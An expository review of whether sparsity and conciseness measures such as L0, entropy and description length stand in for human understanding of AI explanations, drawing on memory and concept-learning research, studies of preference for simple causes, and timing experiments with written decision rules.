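# Sparsity and conciseness as proxies for human understanding of explanations

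## Plausibility, comprehension and the measures that stand in for them

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that explains why a model gave a certain output or how the model works in general. An explanation may be a ranking of the input variables (features) that mattered most, a rule with a few conditions, a highlighted passage of text or a paragraph of plain English. Researchers usually want explanations to be small, and many treat a low count of parts as a sign that people will understand them. Sparsity means having few non-zero or active parts out of many possible ones. Conciseness is how short an explanation is as the reader sees it, measured in words, conditions, lines or concepts. Researchers use both as proxies for human understanding because they are easy to compute, while understanding is hard to measure.

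*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives an example of how shortening an explanation can make it less reliable. A model approves a loan, and one explanation lists six conditions that the applicant meets, on account age, citizenship, income, debt-to-income ratio, credit history and time in employment. Anyone who meets all six is certain to be approved. A shorter explanation keeps only the conditions on income and debt-to-income ratio. It gives the reader four fewer conditions to consider but no longer guarantees the decision, since 2% of the applicants who meet those two are refused.

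Koriche and colleagues call the two-condition version a "clear, digestible answer", and they may well be right. Whether a person understands it better depends on what counts as understanding. The applicant might be able to predict other decisions from it, or might only find it satisfactory. A satisfied applicant could also wrongly conclude that the model uses nothing beyond those two conditions.

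### What a short explanation might improve

Comprehension is how well a person can use an explanation. Experimenters measure it by the person's errors and time on a task. Plausibility is how convincing or acceptable an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is true of the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) defines comprehensibility, justifiability and plausibility by comparing two models made of if-then rules. A model is more comprehensible than another, for a given task, if a person makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases drawn at random from the task's domain. It is more justifiable if it violates fewer of the constraints imposed by the user's prior knowledge, and more plausible if a user is more likely to accept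 it. An experimenter can therefore measure comprehensibility by marking people's answers right or wrong, but plausibility is subjective and can only be measured by asking people.

Their examples show that a model can be easy to apply without being a convincing explanation. One weather model predicts that the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones. Anybody can apply it without error, but it conflicts with everything people know about weather. A model that predicts tomorrow will be about as warm as today is just as easy to apply and fits experience, but few people would accept it as an explanation of a forecast. Two learned rules about cities were also short and easy to apply, but users gave high ratings to the one that predicts a high quality of living for hosts of the Summer Olympics and low ratings to the one that predicts it from the number of music records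 made there and the number of companies.

Fürnkranz and colleagues treat comprehensibility as a precondition of justifiability, and justifiability as a precondition of plausibility. A careful reader follows that order, but the definitions do not require it, because a user can accept a rule at a glance and then misapply it. A study that asks people which explanation they prefer therefore measures only plausibility, even if the participants believe they are reporting what they understood.

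Faithfulness, by contrast, does not depend on the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation represents the model's true reasoning process, and they warn against confusing it with plausibility. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A convincing but false explanation leaves the judge worse off than a clumsy one. They add that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation.

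Good performance on a task does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The case is extreme, but it is a reason to test the three properties separately, because a shorter explanation could raise any of them and lower another.

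Researchers have not settled on a shared vocabulary. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses "plausibility" for whether an explanation appears coherent and understandable, and "utility" for whether it helps a user reach a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. By these definitions, the impression of understanding is part of plausibility, and most comprehension tests would count as tests of utility.

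Two other uses of the word "plausibility" can mislead readers. In research on text classifiers, it often means agreement with passages that human annotators marked as relevant, a practice that *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes alongside asking people directly. This agreement is easy to score once the annotations exist, but it does not require any reader to find the explanation convincing. The word is also used for counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have to change for the output to change. *FCx* (2026), an algorithm for generating them, aims for "distributionally plausible" ones, in which the altered input resembles real data, whatever a person might think of the explanation. A changed loan application that listed forty years of employment for a thirty-year-old would not be plausible in this sense.

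### Measures of size

The simplest measure is L0, the number of non-zero entries in a vector. For an explanation that assigns an importance score to each feature, L0 is the number of features with non-zero scores. The sparsity measure in *FCx* is also an L0 count: the number of features that differ between the original input and the altered one. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few learned units. Their L0 is the average number of units active on an input, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) justifies a low value as making explanations "cognitively accessible".

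An L0 count moves in whole steps, while the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. Designers therefore often use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and train the model to minimise

error + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|),

where the w's are the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each unit of weight costs the same λ, however small the weight already is, so a weight that reduces the error by less than it costs ends at exactly zero. The choice of λ matters a good deal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, places the best interpretability of sparse autoencoders at intermediate values: too weak a penalty leaves features mixed together, and too strong a one discards information.

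For rule-based models, the usual measures are the number of rules and the number of conditions in them. The rule "If the veil is white and the stalk below the ring is silky, the mushroom is poisonous" has two conditions. For text, researchers report the percentage of the input's words that are in the rationale, the part of the input that a model selects as the basis of its prediction. A twelve-word rationale from a sixty-word review is 20% of the input.

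Entropy takes account of how evenly importance spreads over the features. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, divide each score's absolute value by the total, which gives fractions p₁, p₂ and so on that sum to 1, and define complexity as

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_d log p_d).

The entropy is zero when one feature has all the importance and highest when all features share it equally. The paper uses natural logarithms; logarithms to base 2 would give the entropy in bits. The explanations (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have an entropy of zero, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest entropy possible for two features. Averaging several explanations to get a more stable one can therefore make it more complex by this measure, and much of the paper is about combining explanations without that effect.

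Description length is the number of bits needed to state something in an agreed code. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) applies it to stating which k out of d features matter. There are "d choose k" possible answers, so naming the right one takes log₂ of that number in bits. Naming two features out of five takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Naming two out of a hundred takes log₂ 4,950, or 12.3 bits, though L0 is 2 in both cases.

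These measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose that one explanation of a five-feature model gives the features scores of 0.9, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.025, while a more even one gives them 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. The even explanation is sparser by the number of nonzero scores, with two against five, but the lopsided one has lower entropy. Its large score contributes 0.137 bits and each small one 0.133, for a total of about 0.67 bits, compared with exactly 1 bit for the even explanation.

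| Measure | Lopsided | Even | Simpler by this measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | 5 | 2 | Even |
| L1 norm | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Entropy | 0.67 bits | 1 bit | Lopsided |
| Share of features scoring above 0.01 | 100% | 40% | Even |
| Share of features scoring above 0.05 | 20% | 40% | Lopsided |
| Bits to name the features in use, given their number | 0 | 3.3 | Lopsided |

The zero in the last row is correct because a reader who knows that all five features are in use has nothing left to name. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for document-reading models, uses the share of features above a threshold alongside other complexity measures. In this example, moving the threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 reverses that measure's result.

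We cannot tell from arithmetic which of the two explanations a person would find easier. The lopsided one has five items as a written list, but on a bar chart it is one long bar and four slivers that most readers would ignore. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties that researchers ask of explanations, makes a similar point about entropy, which is convenient to compute and may or may not match how people think of complexity. The review also covers effective complexity, the smallest number of important features one must keep for the expected loss to stay within a set tolerance. That number depends on the model's behaviour as well as on the scores, so it partly measures faithfulness.

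All these measures also treat the parts they count as alike. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, ask how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes, which are stored example cases. One prototype can hold far more information than one feature. Cognitive chunks, the units a person handles as single items, also vary with expertise. A clinician may treat "neurological disorder" as one item where the data have a dozen separate diagnoses.

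### Why researchers use proxies, and on what condition

The practical case for proxies is strong. Experiments with people take time and money, and most need approval from an ethics board. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that this may be more than a machine-learning researcher can manage. A formula can score every explanation in a test set in seconds. It can also be part of the training objective, as the L1 penalty is, so that a computer searches for a small model among thousands of candidates, far too many for volunteers to rate.

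The psychological argument for small explanations is that human memory is limited. Bhatt and colleagues make it in half a sentence, saying that people cannot process a lot of information at once. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) builds on an image classifier that describes each class by at most five features. It defends this limit with George Miller's 1956 paper on memory, from which Koriche and colleagues take the number seven. It also reports that a looser limit brings no significant gain in performance on the datasets used to evaluate that classifier. If so, the limit does little harm to performance on those datasets, even if the psychological argument is wrong.

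Rule learners favour short rules partly for a reason unrelated to human understanding, which is that long rules tend to overfit the training data. Fürnkranz and colleagues accept this reason but doubt that shorter rules are also more interpretable. The habit of equating small models with comprehensible ones was already well established by 2000, when Michael Pazzani raised an objection they quote: "there has been no study that shows that people find smaller models more comprehensible".

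Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluations of explanations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, which tests plausibility. Or they may use an explanation to predict the model's output for a given input, which is called simulation and tests comprehension. In a variant, they work out what change to the input would produce a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores explanations by a proxy.

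Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally-grounded evaluation most appropriate once human experiments have validated the class of models, or the penalty, that the proxy rewards. Researchers who show that their method is sparser than its rivals are therefore assuming that someone has already shown sparsity to be the right goal. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

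Some recent work ties these proxies to human data. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) takes its size limits from an earlier human study. *Clarity* (2026) tests sparsity against users' trust. Across its models, which predict through named concepts, sparsity alone correlated with trust at 0.63 (p = 0.09, above the conventional 0.05 threshold). This evidence is suggestive at best, and trust is closer to plausibility than to comprehension.

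Researchers rarely test explainable AI methods on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128, or 0.7%, included such a test. This figure is probably too low, because they searched only titles and abstracts for human studies. They cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five evaluated with users, but argue that even if their own count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%. They write that many authors who ran no human study imply that a property such as conciseness makes an explanation obviously clear.

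Karakaya and Ercetin give a typical example: "Practical interpretability typically relies on identifying only a few influential features." This sentence introduces the assumption that k is much smaller than d, and the experiments then compare how well different algorithms recover those k features. This does no harm in a paper about the limits of recovery, since the theorems hold whether or not anyone understands the result.

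The assumption matters more when it affects which explanation method looks better. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) bases its complexity measure on the explicit assumption that users find explanations with many features difficult. It uses 2,000 security alerts to score four standard methods for assigning importance to features. Integrated Gradients had the lowest entropy, 2.17, and so the best complexity score. It also had the lowest faithfulness correlation, 0.18, against 0.76 for DeepLIFT, whose entropy was almost the same at 2.26. Integrated Gradients' top-ranked features included only 34% of those that security analysts had picked as important, compared with 68% for DeepLIFT.

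## Psychology experiments on memory limits and the preference for simple explanations

Psychologists have studied the memory limits that designers cite to justify caps of five or seven items, what makes a concept hard to learn, and which of two explanations people prefer. None of the experiments in this section involved an explanation of an AI model. The experiments on memory and learning are relevant to comprehension, while those on preference mostly measured plausibility.

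### How much people can hold in mind

In the memory experiments that Miller (1956) reviewed in *The Magical Number Seven*, people heard a list once and tried to repeat it. The results contradicted Miller's initial expectation that memory holds a fixed amount of information, measured in bits. People can recall about seven decimal digits, which at 3.3 bits each is 23 bits. If 23 bits were the limit, they would recall only two or three words drawn at random from a list of 1,000, at about 10 bits each, but they recalled about five. They would also recall 23 binary digits, at one bit each, but they recalled only about nine.

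Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of chunks and hardly depends on how much information each chunk contains. People can therefore remember more by making their chunks bigger. The sequence 101000100111001110 has 18 binary digits, twice as many as most people can repeat. Someone who splits it into groups of three, and knows a digit from 0 to 7 for each possible group, only has to remember 504716.

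In an experiment Miller describes, Sidney Smith taught codes of this kind to 20 people. All the codes helped, but less than expected, apparently because five or ten minutes of study was too short to make the translation automatic. After long practice, Smith himself could repeat about 40 binary digits. A label that stands for several conditions in an explanation may likewise save little effort until the reader knows it well.

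Miller was also much less committed to the number seven than later citations suggest. The number appeared in experiments on both memory and judging the size of a stimulus, and Miller suspected that the match was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, puts the limit at three to five chunks, with an average of about four. Higher estimates come from tasks in which people can group or rehearse the items. Cowan relies on experiments that make grouping and rehearsal difficult, for example by having people keep repeating a single word while they take in the list. The estimate is still open to dispute, and Cowan discusses seven opposing views, including that short-term memory is limited by time rather than number.

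Even if the limit is four chunks, that does not translate into a fixed number of words or features. Cowan defines a chunk as a group of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with the other chunks in use. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are four chunks for a reader who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS, but up to twelve for one who does not. Cowan leaves out experiments with nonsense words because people may store each word as several syllables, so an unfamiliar feature name in an explanation could also take up several chunks.

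Cowan also leaves out tasks in which the items stay visible, since people can look back to refresh their memory. Most explanations of AI models stay visible, on a screen or on paper. The four-chunk limit then applies only to what the reader can keep in mind at one moment, and a list of ten features does not necessarily exceed it.

Some explanations are hard to understand even when all the information is visible. For *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues gave 30 academics bar graphs of fictitious data and asked them to complete sentences describing the graphs. The graphs showed interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For instance, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In a three-way interaction, that difference between carrot and chocolate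 would depend on a third variable, such as whether the cake had icing.

Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. In the key comparisons, the researchers tried to keep the amount of material equal. For example, they compared a pair of two-way interactions with a single three-way interaction that had the same total number of bars. The difficulty therefore came mainly from relating the variables to one another.

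*How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the experiment, reports that participants' confidence dropped along with their performance and that some said they had lost track. Halford nevertheless warned, in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), that an overloaded worker may switch to a simplified version of the task and so make the wrong decision.

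Halford's limit applies to variables that a person must consider together. Suppose a model adds or subtracts points for each of ten features. A reader can go through the list one line at a time and keep only the running total in mind. In a second model, the effect of income depends on age, and that dependence differs between homeowners and tenants, so the reader has to combine all three variables at once. L0 is ten for the first model and three for the second, yet the second could well be harder to use. This is an inference, since the experiment didn't test such models, but it is a good reason not to treat Halford's result as a limit of four features.

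### Which concepts are easy to learn

Counting features also ignores the way a rule combines them. Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) measured how difficult people found concepts with the same number of features but different logical structures. Participants learned to recognise "species" of amoeba that differed in yes-or-no properties of their nuclei. They saw all the possible amoebas for a few seconds, sorted into examples and non-examples, and then classified them one by one.

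Feldman measures difficulty by the length of the shortest logical formula that picks out the right amoebas. Each mention of a feature adds one to the length, and "not" adds nothing. Suppose an amoeba can have one or two nuclei, which are either large or small and either dark or light. This allows eight different amoebas. The two species below have four members each.

| Easy species | Hard species |
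| --- | --- |
| Small, light, one nucleus | Small, light, one nucleus |
| Small, light, two nuclei | Small, dark, two nuclei |
| Small, dark, one nucleus | Large, light, two nuclei |
| Small, dark, two nuclei | Large, dark, one nucleus |

Write a for large, b for dark and c for two nuclei, with a′ for "not a" and + for "or". A formula that lists the members of either species has length 12, because it mentions three features for each of four amoebas. For the easy species, the list is

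a′b′c′ + a′b′c + a′bc′ + a′bc.

Every combination of b and c appears, so neither feature makes any difference, and the formula shrinks to a′, or "small". Its length is 1. The list for the hard species is

a′b′c′ + a′bc + ab′c + abc′.

Any two of these amoebas differ in two features, so no feature can be eliminated. The shortest formula Feldman found groups the terms by size, as a′(b′c′ + bc) + a(b′c + bc′), and has length 10.

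The six types of concept with three features and four members have shortest formulas of length 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. Roger Shepard and colleagues tested all six in 1961 and found that difficulty followed the same order, with the three types with formulas of length 6 about equally hard. Feldman extended the test to 41 types with three or four features, and performance again fell as the formulas got longer.

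Length and whether the examples or the non-examples were the smaller group together explained about half of the variation in performance. The unexplained variation was especially large for concepts with four features, so these results give little support for extrapolating to a model with forty features.

These results support description length better than they support L0. The rule "small, and not both dark and double" and the rule for the hard species both use three features, but the first has length 3 and the second has length 10. Length depends on the language of the formula, though. The rule for the hard species is fairly short in English ("an even number of the properties large, dark and double"), but Feldman's formulas have no symbol for "even".

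Feldman showed participants examples but never the formula, so they also had to find the rule themselves. The experiment therefore measured how easily people learn a pattern, which is related to, but different from, how easily they could apply a written rule. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important in its restricted domain and asked how far it would generalise to other kinds of concept. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, tested regular and highly irregular categories in two dimensions and found that description length accounted well for performance there too.

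### The preference for fewer causes

People may prefer short explanations even when shortness doesn't improve their performance. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms, sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% of the students chose Tritchet's syndrome over any combination of diseases.

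This may have been sound reasoning about probability, since one rare disease is more likely than two equally rare ones together. Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, giving each student one of eight sets of numbers. In the most extreme set, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If those two are independent, about 610 × 620 / 750 = 504 aliens have both, so the two-disease explanation is about ten times as likely. The table shows the results for five of these sets, along with the share of students who would have chosen one disease if choices had matched the probabilities.

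| Odds of one disease to two | Chose one disease | Share if choices matched the odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 : 1 | 94% | 94% |
| 9 : 10 | 89% | 47% |
| 2 : 3 | 61% | 40% |
| 1 : 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 : 10 | 39% | 9% |

The students did take probability into account, but they started with a strong preference for the single disease. Lombrozo fitted a curve to all the choices, which amounts to

ln(odds of choosing one disease) = 1.306 + 0.795 × ln(P₁/P₂),

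where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the one-disease and two-disease explanations. If choices matched the probabilities, the constant would be 0 and the slope 1. The slope did not differ significantly from 1, but the constant was well above 0. Since e to the power 1.306 is 3.7, the students behaved as if the simpler explanation had started out about four times as likely as the complex one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 6. On the fitted curve, they split evenly once the complex explanation was about five times as likely, or about four times if the slope is set to exactly 1.

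Most of this preference disappeared when Lombrozo also stated how many aliens had each pair of diseases. At odds of 2:3, only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of those who had to combine the figures themselves. Inability to do the arithmetic is not the main reason for the preference, because 69% of the students in the earlier experiment solved a separate problem of the same kind. Lombrozo suggests that people rely on simplicity when they have no clear information about probability. Someone reading an explanation of an AI model also usually has no figure for how likely the explanation is to be correct.

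The preference also affected what people believed about the evidence. In a version of the experiment with 108 students, Lombrozo showed them individual aliens testing positive or negative and later asked how common each disease was. When two diseases were twice as likely as one, the students who still chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average. Those who chose two diseases estimated it at 8%, and the true figure was about 7%. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, later varied whether people chose an explanation before or after estimating the frequencies, and found that choosing the simpler explanation against the evidence helped cause this error in recalling the data.

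Pacer and Lombrozo mainly asked which kind of simplicity people prefer. One can count all the causes in an explanation or only the unexplained ones, and in the 2007 experiments both counts favoured the same answer. In the new scenario, Tritchet's and Morad's diseases together cause the symptoms, and Hummel's disease can cause both diseases. Participants could say that the alien had developed the two diseases independently, which gives two causes, both unexplained. Or they could say that Hummel's disease had caused the other two, which gives three causes but only one unexplained. Participants chose the explanation with three causes 83% of the time.

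In a second scenario, Hummel's disease could cause only one other disease, which caused both symptoms. Including Hummel's disease made the explanation longer and still left one unexplained cause. 44% of people included it, which is not significantly different from half. People therefore did not mind an extra cause, and they liked one that removed a coincidence. L0 and word counts would both penalise the extra cause.

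Only 36 people remained in that experiment after almost half failed checks on their reading. In a further experiment with 291 people, participants received information on how often the diseases occurred together and still preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes. They behaved as if the explanation with one unexplained cause had a prior probability (its probability before any evidence) of 0.69. That is close to the estimates from Lombrozo's experiments, which were 0.79 with written figures and 0.68 with individual aliens.

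The preference appears early in life. Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2012) found a similar trade-off between simplicity and probability in preschool children. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations*, Walker and colleagues found that five-year-olds showed a larger bias towards simplicity when asked to explain what they saw, but found no such effect in four-year-olds or six-year-olds.

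### When people prefer more causes

People can prefer more complex explanations when the explanations are everyday ones. In 2017, Zemla and colleagues took 24 answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations in plain language. The questions were about history, law, public health and social policy, and each of 235 participants rated one answer. Answers that seemed more complex got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.49. Ratings also rose with the number of words (0.60) and the number of unexplained causes (0.64), whereas Pacer and Lombrozo's participants had preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes.

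Length may have predicted an answer's quality only because good writers give longer answers. It was no longer a significant predictor when the analysis accounted for how well written each answer seemed. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes a controlled follow-up that avoids much of this problem. Zemla and colleagues gave people explanations with one causal mechanism, a different one, or both, and people preferred the explanation with both.

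Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the task. In Lombrozo's experiments, diseases always cause their symptoms, so one disease can explain all the symptoms and a second adds nothing. One cause is rarely enough to produce a war or a change in the law, and mentioning another makes the outcome seem less surprising. The two mechanisms in Zemla's follow-up could also both be true, so a preference for the pair may show only that people want a more complete explanation. It could also involve the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two claims together to be more likely than one of them alone.

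*Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) offers a way to combine the two sets of results. Simple explanations generally have a higher prior probability, but complex ones often fit the data better. Johnson and colleagues argue that people use simplicity as a cue to prior probability and complexity as a cue to fit, so one rule of thumb favors simple explanations while the other favors complex ones.

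Suppose one disease is four times as common as a certain pair of diseases occurring together, but causes both of a patient's symptoms in only 20% of cases, while the pair causes them in 90%. The odds in favour of the pair are (1/4) × (90/20), or 1.125 to 1, so the complex explanation is slightly more likely. In Lombrozo's design, both explanations guaranteed the symptoms, so the second factor was always 1 and the complex explanation could not gain by making the symptoms more likely.

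*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a later experiment with 544 adults, tested whether the preference for simplicity depends on how causes and effects are arranged. The preference was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects, as in Lombrozo's diagnoses. It was modest when the alternative was two causes that had to act together to produce one effect, and it reversed in the remaining arrangement. The original finding therefore holds for the kind of problem that produced it, but neither a preference for fewer causes nor a preference for fewer unexplained causes holds as a general rule.

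Lim (2018) proposes in the dissertation *Easy Explanations or Elaborate Elucidations?* that people want an explanation to match the complexity of the event it explains. If this is right, a two-feature explanation could seem satisfying for a refused card payment but too simple for a medical diagnosis, even if both came from models of the same size. A fixed target for sparsity would then suit some decisions better than others.

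All these experiments involved only a few causes, while a model may have thousands of features an explanation could mention. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that when there are many possible causes, people's limited resources might lead them to favour fewer causes in total. They cite conflicting evidence on whether people expect causes to be few. One study found that people expect strong causes but not sparse ones, though it involved only two possible causes. In another study, where more causes competed, models of human judgement that assume sparsity did better.

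## Decision rules: which kinds of length slow people down

Unlike Feldman's participants, someone reading an explanation of an AI model usually has the rule in writing and only needs to apply it. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues lengthened written rules in several ways and timed people using them. They published the full results in a technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019).

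The rules were decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules, one per line. The reader finds the line whose condition holds and reads off the output. A learning algorithm can produce a decision set as the model itself or as an approximation of a neural network.

### Three questions about one set of rules

The rules below follow the format of the experiment. They describe what one alien likes to eat.

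| If it is ... | the alien wants ... |
| --- | --- |
| the weekend and raining | fruit and grains |
| the weekend and snowing | vegetables and grains |
| a weekday | dairy or spices |

A dictionary next to the rules lists the foods in each group. Apples are fruit, carrots are vegetables and rice is a grain. Suppose it is a rainy weekend.

In a simulation question, participants choose what to recommend. Only the first line applies, so the answer is a fruit and a grain, such as apples and rice. In a verification question, they see a recommendation, say carrots and rice, and judge whether it will satisfy the alien. It won't, because the first line requires fruit. In a counterfactual question, they judge whether that verdict would change if it were snowing instead of raining. It would, because the second line would then apply, and carrots and rice satisfy it.

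The questions were about aliens so that people couldn't answer from their own knowledge of food. Each question was about a different alien, so nothing learned from one set of rules helped with the next. Half of the experiments used recipes, and the other half used medicines for alien symptoms, with the same logical structure. Lage and colleagues wanted the medicines to feel like a high-stakes decision and the recipes like a trivial one. But because people have no prior knowledge of these aliens, a rule about them can hardly seem right or wrong, so the results concern comprehension rather than plausibility.

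Each domain had three experiments. The first used sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines, and the output on each line listed 2 or 5 groups of food or medicine. In the third, the conditions that applied to the alien appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the set, while the number of lines stayed the same.

The second experiment varied the number of concepts (1, 3 or 5) and whether they had names. A concept here is a combination of conditions that can recur in the rules. In an example from Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, an earlier experiment by the same group, "windy" stands for "checking the news or coughing". With the name, the reader needs two lines:

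- If checking the news or coughing, then windy.
- If weekend and windy, then fruit and grains.

Without the name, one longer line does the same work:

- If weekend and (checking the news or coughing), then fruit and grains.

Both papers predicted that names would save time.

### The cost of each kind of length

The table shows how each change affected response time in seconds, averaged over the three kinds of question. Lage and colleagues counted only correct answers and compared each person's times with that person's own average.

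| Change to the rules | Medicine | Recipes | Significant in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 | Medicine |
| One more group in each output | +2.4 | +1.6 | Medicine |
| One more concept | +6.0 | +5.9 | Both |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 | Both |
| One more repetition | +1.9 | +0.9 | Neither |

"Significant" here means significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 66 tests, a p-value had to be below about 0.0008. Lage and colleagues write that the number of lines had a significant effect only for recipes, but their table shows a significant effect only for medicine (p = 0.00001, compared with 0.003 for recipes). The estimated effects in the two domains are close.

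An extra concept slowed readers down five or six times as much as an extra line. This is probably partly because the questions required readers to use every concept, but they could skip most of the extra lines after glancing at their conditions.

Naming concepts slowed people down, the reverse of what the researchers expected. Each named concept needs an extra line to define it, and the sets had three concepts on average. At the rate in the table, three extra lines should add only about 3 seconds, which leaves 5 to 10 seconds of the slowdown unexplained. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions made the set harder to scan, or that people would rather work out the answer from one long line than from two short ones.

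The names may also have been unhelpful. "Windy" is an odd label for someone who is checking the news or coughing, and a participant new to it had a few seconds to learn it. Memory research has found that grouping items helps once the groups are familiar. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster.

The type of question mattered as much as the length of the rules. In the first experiment, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, while lengthening the rules from 2 lines to 10 added about 9 seconds. People also made significantly more mistakes on counterfactual questions. Both results make sense if people had to simulate the original case and then repeat the simulation with the change.

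None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. The closest to significance was the number of groups in each output, in the medicine domain (p = 0.011 before correction). Participants were told to put accuracy first and speed second, so they could take longer over a set they found difficult and still get the answer right. Lage and colleagues would expect more errors under a time limit, but in their pilot studies people under time pressure tended to guess, and accuracy was much lower.

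After each question, participants also rated how hard the rules were to use, from 1 to 5. These ratings mostly followed the same pattern as response time. Each extra concept added about 0.2 points and each extra line about 0.05.

### How well the numbers hold up

Narayanan and colleagues had used the same kind of rules a year earlier, but only with verification questions. They recruited 600 people and analysed data from 452. An extra line slowed people by 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times as much as in the later experiment, and an extra concept slowed them by 4.6 to 8.4 seconds. People were 12 to 15 seconds faster when concepts were written out instead of named, so the surprising result about names appeared in both rounds and both domains.

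Other results changed between the two experiments. In the earlier one, each repetition added a little over 2 seconds, and this effect was significant for recipes. Accuracy in the medicine domain fell significantly as sets got longer and rose significantly as the number of concepts increased. Narayanan and colleagues wondered whether unfamiliar concepts had forced people to concentrate. There was no sign of this in the later experiment, where the estimated effects of concepts on accuracy were slightly negative.

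In the later experiment, Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, but analysed only 367 of them. Almost all the rest had failed the practice questions. Some of those were probably rushing to get paid, but Lage and colleagues also think the tasks were hard for laypeople. The figure of 1 second per line therefore describes people who were already comfortable with this sort of logic. Longer rules might have slowed the other 533 down more, or led them to wrong answers.

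Everyone received $3 however long they took, which works out to about $9 an hour at the average of 19 minutes and $15 an hour for someone who finished in 12. This gave people a reason to dislike anything that slowed them down, so the agreement between difficulty ratings and response times is weaker evidence than it looks. Lage and colleagues raise this problem and ask whether people would still prefer the same rules without a task to finish.

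The researchers also wrote all the rules by hand. They made one decision set for each combination of settings and reused it for the three questions with the words shuffled. If the ten-line set was awkward for some other reason, that would look like an effect of length. The rules also didn't describe a model, so there was nothing for them to be faithful to. An algorithm that cuts a set from ten lines to five usually changes some of the predictions too.

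### Tables and trees

Showing the same model in a different format can change how well people understand it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees and two kinds of rules. Propositional rules test one variable at a time ("income is above 30,000"), while oblique rules test a weighted sum of several variables. People answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables than with the other formats, and voted tables the easiest to use.

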